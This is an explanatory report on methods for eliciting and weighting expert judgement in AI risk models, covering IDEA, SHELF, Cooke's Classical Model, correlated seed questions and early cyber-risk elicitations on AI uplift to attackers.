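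The experts then discuss the chart, which identifies them by code name. The facilitator asks what could make the true value especially high or low, but doesn't seek agreement. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst usually averages the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. Averaging this way is easy to explain but can hide a disagreement. If one expert says 5% to 15% and another says 45% to 55%, the average range is 25% to 35%, and neither expert expects the true value to be there. The guide acknowledges that in reanalyses of 73 elicitation studies, averaging the limits did worse than averaging whole probability distributions.

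### Does the format reduce overconfidence?

Experts are overconfident if their 80% ranges contain the truth less than 80% of the time. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four questions in three studies of between 21 and 34 specialists in public health or ecology. Rescaled to 80% confidence, the specialists' ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. In the two studies that compared formats, specialists were less overconfident with the four questions than with three questions and a fixed confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the benefit could be anything from negligible to large.

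Asking for the two limits separately may be part of the reason. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe an earlier experiment in which this slightly reduced overconfidence compared with asking for a range in one go, perhaps because people searched their knowledge twice.

The order of the questions seems to matter less. Advocates of the format ask for the limits first so that experts don't fix on a best guess and then build a narrow range around it. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three online experiments with 550 members of the public. Asking for the best guess first did not make the ranges narrower or worse calibrated. Asking for it last made the best guesses slightly more accurate across the pooled experiments. With either order, the rescaled 80% ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time. The crude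 rescaling explains little of this shortfall, because the participants' average confidence was already about 74%.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the discussion round more realistically in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish, and later obtained 13 of the true values. Among the 58 people who completed both rounds, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

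That improvement is about one more correct range out of 13. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without a discussion, so the gain may have come just from thinking again. Pooling the ranges didn't help by itself, since groups and individuals both scored 69% in the first round. But Park and Budescu found that pooling reduced overconfidence when they reanalysed two other datasets with several ways of combining ranges, so how the ranges are combined may matter. Without evidence about a particular expert, an analyst should probably expect an 80% range to contain the truth about two-thirds of the time.

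### Agreeing on one distribution with SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) ends with a probability distribution that the whole group accepts. After training and a practice problem, the experts declare their interests and share their evidence. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median (the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below) and two quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group to start the discussion.

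Experts may never agree on what they personally believe, so in SHELF the facilitator asks them what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator then tells the group some consequences of the proposed curve and adjusts it until everyone accepts it. One such consequence might be "You are saying there is one chance in twenty that the agent accepts more than half of all forgeries".

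Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tried this with three specialists planning a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. On ten questions with known answers, SHELF did better than a simple average on all three scoring measures and better than an average weighted by past accuracy on two. But both averages used answers the experts had given alone, while SHELF included a discussion. A comparison with the second-round average from IDEA would have been fairer. On the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people, one expert's first answers differed greatly from the others' but moved closer to them in the meeting, so much of SHELF's advantage may have come from clearing up a misunderstanding.

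The SHELF distributions also tended to be narrower, which could reflect shared knowledge or shared overconfidence. For an AI risk panel, IDEA is probably the safer default because it keeps each expert's final estimate, including disagreements that could change the decision. SHELF makes more sense when the experts hold complementary evidence and the user needs a single defensible distribution.

### Ambiguous questions and chains of events

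The question "How often does the reviewer miss a forgery?" is ambiguous. In the auditor's test, the reviewer missed 18% of all the forgeries and 34% of those that the filter had missed, so one expert could answer 18%, another could answer 34%, and both would be right. A better question would be, "Out of 100 forgeries that have passed the filter and the agent, how many will the reviewer miss?"

This matters whenever the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a chain. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. In the invoice case, using the reviewer's overall 18% instead of the 34% gives the wrong answer of 1.08%.

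In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model cyberattacks by asking how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did. An expert should take this to mean that every earlier step has succeeded. Murray and colleagues point out that such a chain gives the overall chance of success but can't be used to answer other questions about how the steps are related. It is also unreliable after a change to the safeguards, such as switching off the filter. To predict the effect of a change, the panel should estimate the probabilities separately for busy and quiet weeks.

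Even carefully drafted questions can be ambiguous. The agencies that collected the reef data checked the 14 questions, but two were still unclear enough to produce widely varying answers. One participant gave a starfish density of 60, then corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. One group shown in the guide had an average of 10.16, although all but one member had guessed 0.5 or less. After discussion the average fell to 0.32; the true value was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues recommend stating the time, place and units, having at least two outside specialists review the questions, and giving the panel practice questions. They also suggest asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

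### Anchoring on a baseline

People shown a number tend to give estimates too close to it, even if it is irrelevant. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of forgeries, but the briefing gives last year's figure of 10% and every expert moves only halfway from that figure to the true one. They will all say 20%, and averaging their answers won't remove the error.

Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend holding back background data until after the first round. Murray and colleagues instead give their experts past rates and incident reports when they ask for estimates, which makes sense because uplift is measured from a baseline. They also tested whether an expert reviewer would accept wrong baseline figures. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But this was one person looking for mistakes, so it doesn't show how a panel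 would respond to a plausible baseline that is too low.

As a compromise, the facilitator can leave the official baseline out of the briefing and reveal it only after each expert has given their own. The experts can then revise their baselines and estimate the uplift. With a large enough panel, the facilitator could also withhold the official baseline from half the experts throughout and see whether the two groups' estimates differ.

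Experts also anchor on their own first answers. In the reef study, people who stayed for the second round typically changed their best guess on only three of the 13 questions, although about two-thirds of those changes were improvements. The facilitator can encourage revision by asking, "If you learned that your first answer was much too low, what would be the most likely reason?"

### Fitting distributions and running the model

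To use a range in a calculation, the analyst turns it into a *distribution*, a curve showing how plausible each value is. Murray and colleagues use *beta distributions* for probabilities because these curves stay between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. Suppose the expert on the agent's acceptance rate approves the rescaled 90% range of 0.15 to 0.60. A beta distribution with parameters 4 and 8, whose height at *x* is proportional to *x*³(1 − *x*)⁷, peaks at 0.30 and has 90% of its area within that range. Its mean is 0.33 because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

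Treating the best guess as the peak of the fitted curve is an assumption. IDEA doesn't specify whether a best guess is the most likely value, the median or the mean, so the analyst should ask the expert which they meant, or show them the curve.

The analyst can then run a *Monte Carlo simulation*. The computer draws one value for each uncertain quantity from its distribution, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. If only the agent's acceptance rate is uncertain, the average share of forgeries paid is 2.27%, compared with 2.04% from the best guess. About 21% of the runs exceed the company's 3% limit, so on this expert's view there is about a one in five chance that the company is over the limit. The company would miss this risk if it looked only at the best guess.

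### Three misleading shortcuts

Multiplying everyone's most likely values instead of running the simulation is misleading, especially for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues fit these with a *PERT distribution*, whose mean is (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. Suppose the company most likely receives 20 forgeries a year but could receive anywhere from 10 to 90. The most likely loss from each one paid is $10,000, with limits of $2,000 and $78,000. The means are 30 forgeries and $20,000. With a 2.04% chance of paying each forgery, the most likely values give a yearly loss of $4,080, but the expected loss is $12,240, three times as much. The expected loss can still miss rare disasters. Murray and colleagues warn that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss rather than how much individual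 losses vary, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

Another shortcut is to draw every uncertain value independently. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert gives each step the same distribution as the agent's acceptance rate above. The expert may be unsure about all three for the same reason, such as not knowing how skilled the attackers are.

| Calculation | Chance that all three steps succeed |
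|---|---|
| Multiply the best guesses | 2.7% |
| Simulate, drawing the three rates independently | 3.7% on average |
| Simulate, with one shared rate for all three steps | 5.5% on average |

With a shared rate, the true figure also has about a 3% chance of exceeding 21.6%, which is far less likely if the rates are independent. The remedy is to add the common cause to the graph and ask about each step separately for skilled and unskilled attackers. Murray and colleagues allow for common causes in this way but don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success. They acknowledge that more people might try an attack that is more likely to work, in which case treating the two as unrelated would understate the expected harm.

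The last shortcut is to average the experts' probabilities before running the model. Suppose one expert thinks that, in busy weeks, the filter and the reviewer each miss 10% of forgeries, and another thinks they miss 70% and 50%. Averaging first gives 40% and 30%, so both checks fail 12% of the time. Running the model for each expert gives 1% and 35%, which average 18%. Averaging first mixes one expert's view of the filter with the other's view of the reviewer, so it ignores that the second expert is more pessimistic about both. It also hides the range from 1% to 35%.

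Averaging first can work well if the experts' errors are random and unrelated from one question to the next, because the errors partly cancel before the model multiplies the values. But an expert who distrusts one safeguard often distrusts the others too, so Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random for each run and draw every value from that expert's distributions. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, which makes sense only if the analyst has no good evidence that some are more accurate than others.

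## Weighting experts by their calibration

Analysts can get such evidence from *seed questions*, whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts do not. The experts answer these along with the questions the analyst wants answered, and the analyst gives more weight to the experts who do better on the seeds. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the *Classical Model*, at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Analysts have since applied it to problems ranging from nuclear accidents to melting ice sheets.

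### The Classical Model step by step

The expert answers each question with a 5% point, a 50% point and a 95% point, which are the values they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Suppose a seed question is how many of 200 test forgeries the company's filter missed last March. Expert A answers 20, 60 and 120. The true number is 44, which lies between A's 5% and 50% points.

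The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many seeds, a perfectly calibrated expert would find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in them. These are the counts for two invented experts on ten seeds:

| | Below 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration, on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
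| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

B's ranges contained the truth only four times out of ten, so B looks badly overconfident. To measure how badly, the analyst uses a formula that Cooke (2016) sets out in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*:

statistic = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

*N* is the number of seeds, *s* is the share of true values that fell in a bin, and *p* is the share that should have. The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. For A, the statistic is

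20 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)) = 0.89.

For B the statistic is 15.0. The *calibration score* is a *p-value*, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. If the seeds are independent, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives a score of 0.83 for A and 0.0018 for B. With ten seeds, 0.83 is the highest possible score, because a perfect match would require half a true value to fall in a bin.

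Low scores like B's are common. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies, and about three-quarters were below 0.05.

An expert can be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so the Classical Model also has an *information score*. For each seed, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the truth and every expert's answers, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's score on that seed is

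Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

where *r* is the share of the range's width that each bin takes up. If the range for the March seed runs from 0 to 200, A's answers score 0.41. If B answered 40, 60 and 90, a spread half as wide as A's, B would score 0.98. An expert can raise this score just by giving narrower answers, whether or not they are right.

An expert's weight is their average information score over all the seeds multiplied by their calibration score. If the averages are 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B, then A's weight is 0.83 × 0.8, or 0.66, and B's is 0.0018 × 1.6, or 0.003. B gets only about 0.4% of the total weight, despite being twice as informative, because A's calibration score is about 460 times B's. Cooke notes that calibration strongly dominates the weights, and that information mainly matters between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

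The last element is a cut-off calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. Cooke includes it so that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected scores only by stating their true beliefs. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries different values. For each value, the analyst combines the remaining experts' distributions in a weighted average and scores that average on the seeds as if it were another expert. The best cut-off gives the average the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, mentions that some practitioners instead set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight.

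### How much a few seeds can change

The weights can matter a lot. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that the company pays more than 3% of forgeries, and B thinks there is a 60% chance. The combined figure is 40% with equal weights and 20.2% with the weights above.

But those weights depend on very little evidence. If two of B's six misses, one at each end, had fallen inside B's ranges, the counts would be 2, 3, 3 and 2. B's calibration score would rise from 0.0018 to 0.10, B's share of the weight from 0.4% to 20%, and the combined figure from 20% to 28%. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, but few experts will answer that many questions.

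A study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, shows the same instability. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recalculated the experts' weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which questions were left out.

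### Performance weights against equal weights

Two kinds of test measure whether performance weights improve the answers. *In-sample* tests score the combined answer on the same seeds that determined the weights. They overstate how well the Classical Model performs because the analyst has already chosen the cut-off that does best on those seeds. *Cross-validation* sets the weights with some of the seeds and scores the answer on the rest.

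In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) did both for 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. For cross-validation, they used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and averaged the results over every way of choosing that 80%. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, including the first 33. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried training sets of every size on 62 studies.

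| Test | Studies | Performance weights did better in | Typical ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample, Colson and Cooke | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| Cross-validation, Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cross-validation, Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |
| Cross-validation, Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 | 2.25 |

Each answer's score is its calibration times its information. The last column shows the ratio of the performance-weighted answer's score to the equal-weighted answer's, as a geometric mean over the studies. More than half of the in-sample advantage disappears in cross-validation, but the rest is unlikely to be luck. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins in 33 studies would be about one in a thousand.

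The averages also hide large differences between studies. In Colson and Cooke's cross-validation, performance weights scored about 7.5 times as high as equal weights in a study of errors by flight crews, but less than half as high in a study of surgical procedures. Performance weights had looked fine in-sample in the surgical study, so a good in-sample result doesn't guarantee a good result in cross-validation.

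On seeds not used to set the weights, Cooke and colleagues found an average calibration score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights still won overall because they gave much narrower ranges, with only a modest loss of calibration. That is a good trade-off for someone who needs a precise estimate, but less so for a laboratory that wants to know whether a risk could exceed a limit, since its main concern is that the ranges contain the truth.

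For single best estimates, most of the benefit comes from combining the experts' whole distributions, even with equal weights, rather than averaging their medians. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted one. Weighting by performance therefore reduced the errors by only a further factor of about 1.13.

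Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among imaginary experts, so that an imaginary expert might have one person's answer to the first seed and another's to the second. If skill didn't persist from one seed to the next, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. If only chance were at work, the real experts' average calibration score would have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. Weighting the experts in those studies would add instability without any benefit.

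### Clemen's objections

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the Classical Model gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and how well it performs out of sample.

An expert could sometimes improve their calibration score by answering dishonestly. Suppose an expert knows the answers to all ten seeds. Reporting them honestly, with narrow ranges around the truth, would put every true value in the two middle bins. Even if the values split evenly between those bins, the calibration score would be 0.55. By deliberately setting one range too high and another too low, the expert could match A's 0.83. Cooke's guarantee about honesty applies in the long run and to the whole set of answers, so it doesn't rule this out on ten questions. A panellist is unlikely to know all the answers, but one with a strong interest in the outcome might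 try something similar. Mixing the seeds in with the other questions makes that harder.

In his reply, Cooke argues that rewarding each answer separately has a worse drawback. He imagines two experts who forecast rain on 1,000 days, each using every probability from 5% to 95% equally often. The first expert's probabilities match how often it rains, so it rains on 5% of the days when the forecast is 5%, for example. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A standard method that scores each forecast separately gives the second expert a higher score (0.835) than the first (0.665), even though only the first is calibrated.

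Cooke's preference makes more sense for a risk model than for forecasting in general. A risk model multiplies the stated probabilities, so events given a 30% probability need to happen about 30% of the time. But someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be better off with the second expert in this example, who is always on the right side of 50%.

Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the result on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed them, but objected to the method because removing a question raises the relative weight of the experts who did badly on it, who are the wrong people to predict its answer.

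Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so the full record gives them equal weight and their combined probability of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head instead lowers the probability of heads to 32%.

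Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split the questions in half, calculated weights from each half, and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. But each panel supplied two of the comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than 26 separate studies would be.

Researchers still disagree about the merits of performance weights, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng tested 40 studies by removing one seed question at a time and found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights, although some of their figures differ greatly from those of the standard software. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research that supports it, so more tests by outsiders,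 like the small one by Williams and colleagues, would help.

### When the seeds are related

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the ten seeds are the numbers of forgeries that ten companies' filters missed in December, and a new kind of forgery appeared that month and got past every filter. All ten true values might fall above an expert's 95% points. The formula would then count ten separate mistakes, although the expert failed to foresee only one thing.

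Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related seeds. About 5% of them should have had calibration scores below 0.05. With the most strongly related seeds in the simulations, 14% did with ten seeds, 25% with 20, and 68% with 100. Adding seeds made the problem worse because the formula counts each one as new evidence, although it mostly repeats information from the others. The 100 seeds carried only as much information as about 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

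The simplest correction replaces *N* in the formula with the number of independent seeds that would provide the same information. If the ten invoice seeds provide only as much information as five independent ones, B's statistic halves to 7.5, its calibration score rises from 0.0018 to 0.057, and its share of the weight rises from 0.4% to 11%. The standard software has a setting for this, but until now analysts have had no statistical basis for choosing its value.

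Calleo then estimated the effect in three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth. The studies had 21, 18 and 20 seeds, equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. Eight of the seeds in the political violence study, for example, were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016. The estimates depend on how the seeds are assumed to be related, and under other reasonable assumptions the 21 seeds could be equivalent to anywhere from 8 to 15 independent ones.

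If every true value is higher than an expert predicted, the expert may be biased, or something unexpected may have pushed all the values up at once. We cannot tell which from only one set of outcomes.

Most low scores stay low after the correction. On political violence, all 15 experts who had answered every seed scored below 0.001 before it, and only one came near 0.05 afterwards. In Calleo's simulations, the correction made the combined forecasts slightly worse, because the uncorrected weights had mainly penalized experts who deserved low weights. Calleo recommends the correction for interpreting scores and setting cut-offs. In the same simulations, performance weights clearly beat equal weights when there was no cut-off, but did little or no better when the analyst chose the cut-off that performed best on the seeds. This is a reason for a small panel not to use a cut-off.

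Related seeds also make it harder to test performance weights. If an unexpected event affected most of the seeds in a study, experts who happened to anticipate it will do well on both the seeds that set the weights and those that test them. Calleo therefore suggests keeping related seeds in the same group when dividing them for cross-validation. The studies above mostly divided seeds at random, so their results may overstate how well the weights would work on new questions.

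### What could serve as seeds for AI risk

Seed questions should resemble the questions the assessment needs to answer. Williams and colleagues pass on advice to prefer questions from the experts' own field over those from neighbouring fields, and questions about future events over those about past ones. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing the experiment that would answer the real question if it were practical, then looking for similar experiments that someone has done but not published. AI laboratories and their customers have many such unpublished results.

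| Source | Example for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | How many of 300 new test invoices did the agent's latest version process correctly? | It measures what people know about capability, which is only part of the risk |
| Incident counts | How many forged invoices will the company's bank record among its customers next quarter? | The count leaves out forgeries that nobody notices |
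| Red-team outcomes | In how many of 50 attempts did hired attackers get a forgery past the agent? | Real attackers may be more or less skilled |
| Staged tests of staff | How many of 100 test forgeries did reviewers miss in the last week of the month? | Reviewers who suspect a test may take more care |

The laboratory trial of novices described in the first section would have made a good seed question before its results were published, because anyone who relied on benchmark scores would probably have expected far more people to finish the core tasks. Now that the result is public, the question is useless for experts who are allowed to look things up, as they are under the IDEA protocol. Seed questions for such panels need answers that are unpublished or still in the future.

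Experts who work at the laboratory that built the agent may already know its evaluation results. The analyst should leave seed questions about those results out of these experts' scores, or take the seed questions from a different laboratory.

AI seeds are also especially likely to be related. If a new model is better than everyone expected, it will probably do better than expected on all ten benchmarks in a set of seeds. Ten results from one model may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones. A better set would include a couple of questions from each of several sources, such as the agent's test results, the bank's records and the reviewers' speed. The analyst should also record the model, date and type of quantity for every seed, since Calleo's method needs that information to estimate how closely the seeds are related.

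Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists a 2012 application of the method to information security, probably the closest of its established uses to AI risk. But none of the validation studies above can show whether skill on AI seeds predicts skill on the rare harms that worry people most, because they compare one set of seeds with another, and someone must know the answer to a question before it can be used as a seed. Even in ordinary applications, as Colson and Cooke point out, analysts rarely observe the quantities they wanted to know.

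There are good reasons to doubt that the skill carries over completely. An expert can learn from experience that reviewers miss between 10% and 50% of forgeries, but nobody gets regular feedback on events that happen once in 10,000 tries. Checking such estimates also takes a very large number of cases. If an expert correctly gives each of 1,000 independent events a probability of one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) studied 6,761 forecasts and found that differences between the questions explained more of the variation in performance than differences between the experts. An expert's score may therefore depend a good deal on which questions the analyst asked.

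The graph partly solves this problem. The company cannot observe many successful frauds, but each of its three checks fails between 10% and 60% of the time, which is often enough to measure with a hundred test forgeries. Seed questions about the separate checks are close to what the panel has to estimate. The graph then combines the panel's answers into the smaller probability that a fraud succeeds, though this works only if the graph is right.

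### Does skill with quantities carry over to arrows?

A good calibration score doesn't show that an expert has the right graph. The fraud investigator who forgot about busy weeks still gave the correct average failure rate for each check. The investigator would do as well on seed questions about those averages as the clerk, whose graph is correct, and the auditor, who drew a false arrow from the filter to the reviewer. Weighting the three experts by their answers to such questions would not favour the correct graph.

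Some other quantities do distinguish between the graphs. The table gives the answer that follows from each expert's graph, in forgeries per hundred:

| Seed question | Investigator | Clerk | Auditor | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many test forgeries does the reviewer miss? | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| How many does the reviewer miss, of those the filter missed? | 18 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| How many does the reviewer miss with the filter switched off? | 18 | 18 | 34 | 18 |

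The second question reveals the common cause missing from the investigator's model, and the third reveals the false arrow in the auditor's. Both have numerical answers, so the Classical Model can score them in the usual way. An AI risk panel should therefore include seed questions about two safeguards failing together and about the effects of past changes to a system. The third question needs an experiment, but the company can run one cheaply by switching off the filter for test invoices only.

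Seed questions are usually about simpler quantities, even when the experts are estimating a whole network. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, weighted eight experts by their answers to seed questions before combining their views on how steel moves through the American economy. A typical seed question in such a study might be what fraction of the country's pig iron Indiana consumes. An expert could know that figure and still be wrong about where the material goes next. The large validation studies have the same limitation, because they score experts on quantities, not on the links between them.

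A more direct approach would be to use causal arrows that someone has already tested by experiment as seeds. None of the studies above tests this proposal. The analyst would collect results from unpublished trials in which a company or laboratory had changed one thing at random and measured another. For example, a trial might have tested whether hiding the agent's explanation made reviewers catch more forgeries, or whether a longer list of approved suppliers made the filter miss more. The expert would give a probability that each effect exists, and the analyst would score it by the squared difference from the result, counting a real effect as 1 and no effect as 0. An expert who says 80% scores 0.04 if the effect is real and 0.64 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

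Such seeds are easier to create for AI systems than for volcanoes or ice sheets, because a laboratory can produce many of them by changing a model's instructions or tools and running it again. But distinguishing an expert who is right about 80% of arrows from one who is right about 60% takes around 80 independent seeds. Using only experiments with clear results also makes the seeds unrepresentative, because disputed arrows in a risk model are likely to be ones for which experiments give unclear results. The novice trial, for example, couldn't be an arrow seed, because its results left open whether language models helped or hindered.

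Arrow seeds also name both variables for the expert, so they test whether someone can judge a link after hearing about it. The investigator, however, never thought of busy weeks. To test whether experts can think of such causes themselves, the facilitator could describe a real system as it was before a failure, leave out what the investigation found, and ask each expert what might make its safeguards fail together. The score would be the share of the confirmed causes that the expert named, with some penalty for long lists. Until somebody has tried this, it seems safest to use performance weights only for probabilities, and to judge a proposed arrow by its mechanism and evidence, regardless of the score of the expert who proposed it.

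## What the first AI risk elicitations did and found

Most of the first studies to use these methods on AI concern cyberattacks, partly because criminals were already using AI by 2025 and partly because incident records are better for cyberattacks than in most fields. Panels in these studies supplied probabilities and ratings, but other people had already chosen the causal links.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop on how much a language model would help criminals write malicious software. Later that year, Murray and colleagues built the nine cyberattack models mentioned in earlier sections and presented one of them, on ransomware, to a panel of nine. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson,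 Raman and colleagues, 2026) sketches a Bayesian network for phishing as a way to set limits on risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks.

### Who supplied the structure

| Study | Where the structure came from | What the panel supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Malware workshop | The researchers, with advice from cybersecurity experts | The probability of one step |
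| Ransomware panel | The researchers, using a public list of attackers' tactics; experts reviewed the result | 50 estimates per person |
| Phishing network | The researchers, using published reports | Nothing, as there was no panel |
| Survey of 24 risks | No causal structure, only a list of risks from earlier literature | Ratings and probabilities for each risk |

For the nine cyberattack models, the public list was MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. For each attack, the researchers decided which tactics had to succeed and left out the rest. If a tactic had several possible techniques, they also decided whether the attacker needed all of them to work, could try them all and needed only one to work, or had to pick one.

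Decisions like these can matter more than the probability estimates. Suppose two techniques work 30% and 40% of the time, independently. An attacker who needs both to work succeeds 12% of the time. An attacker who can try both and needs only one to work succeeds 58% of the time, and one who must choose a single technique succeeds 30% or 40% of the time. Two experts who agree on both probabilities could therefore give risk estimates that differ almost fivefold.

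Experts had some influence on the structure. Four of them helped choose the nine scenarios, and one expert reviewed each finished model, mainly to check its values. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a finished model may bias a reviewer towards it. They suggest having several experts build models first and then looking for agreement, which would be more expensive. The experiment with falsified figures, described earlier, doesn't show whether experts would agree on the structure either, because it tested probabilities and not arrows. The ransomware study therefore tested how experts fill in a graph they are given, but not whether they would have drawn the same one.

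A catalogue of attackers' tactics is a sensible starting point and makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't prompt anyone to think of common causes on the defenders' side. For example, few security staff are at work on a holiday weekend, so several steps of an attack become easier at once. Leaving out such a cause is like leaving busy weeks out of the invoice model.

The studies also have people in common. At least three participants in the malware workshop later co-wrote the ransomware study. The 24-risk survey has many co-authors, including each of the three cyber studies' lead authors, and many of these co-authors sat on the survey's panel. A few people from the other studies would hardly change an average across 272 experts, but the overlap means the studies aren't fully independent checks on each other.

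### From a hacking puzzle to a probability

The malware workshop tried to establish what a benchmark score implies about harm, a question left over from the first section. It used Cybench, a benchmark of about 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle is listed with the fastest human team's solving time, a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked participants how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware if this were the hardest puzzle the group's language model could solve. They told participants that the chance without a language model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

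The researchers invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Participants worked in two separate groups. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. These are the average final estimates, calculated from the individual answers in the paper's appendix, which lists seven people for the two easiest puzzles and five for the rest:

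| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a rise from 25% to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. But none of the five final estimates for the hardest puzzle falls in the second range. Three people in group A said 70% or 75% and two in group B said 38%, and nobody had reconciled the two groups' views. If the rest of the attack stayed the same, group A's figure would make the expected damage 2.9 times the baseline, and group B's 1.5 times.

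Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that producing real malware involves handling many connected problems at once, unlike solving isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. The groups therefore disagreed partly about the structure of the causal graph. Group B had in mind two more variables between solving puzzles and producing malware, which were coping with a messy project and skill in using AI. The facilitators could have added both to the graph and asked each group about them separately. The workshop recorded only the final probability, so we can't tell which of the two accounts for most of the gap.

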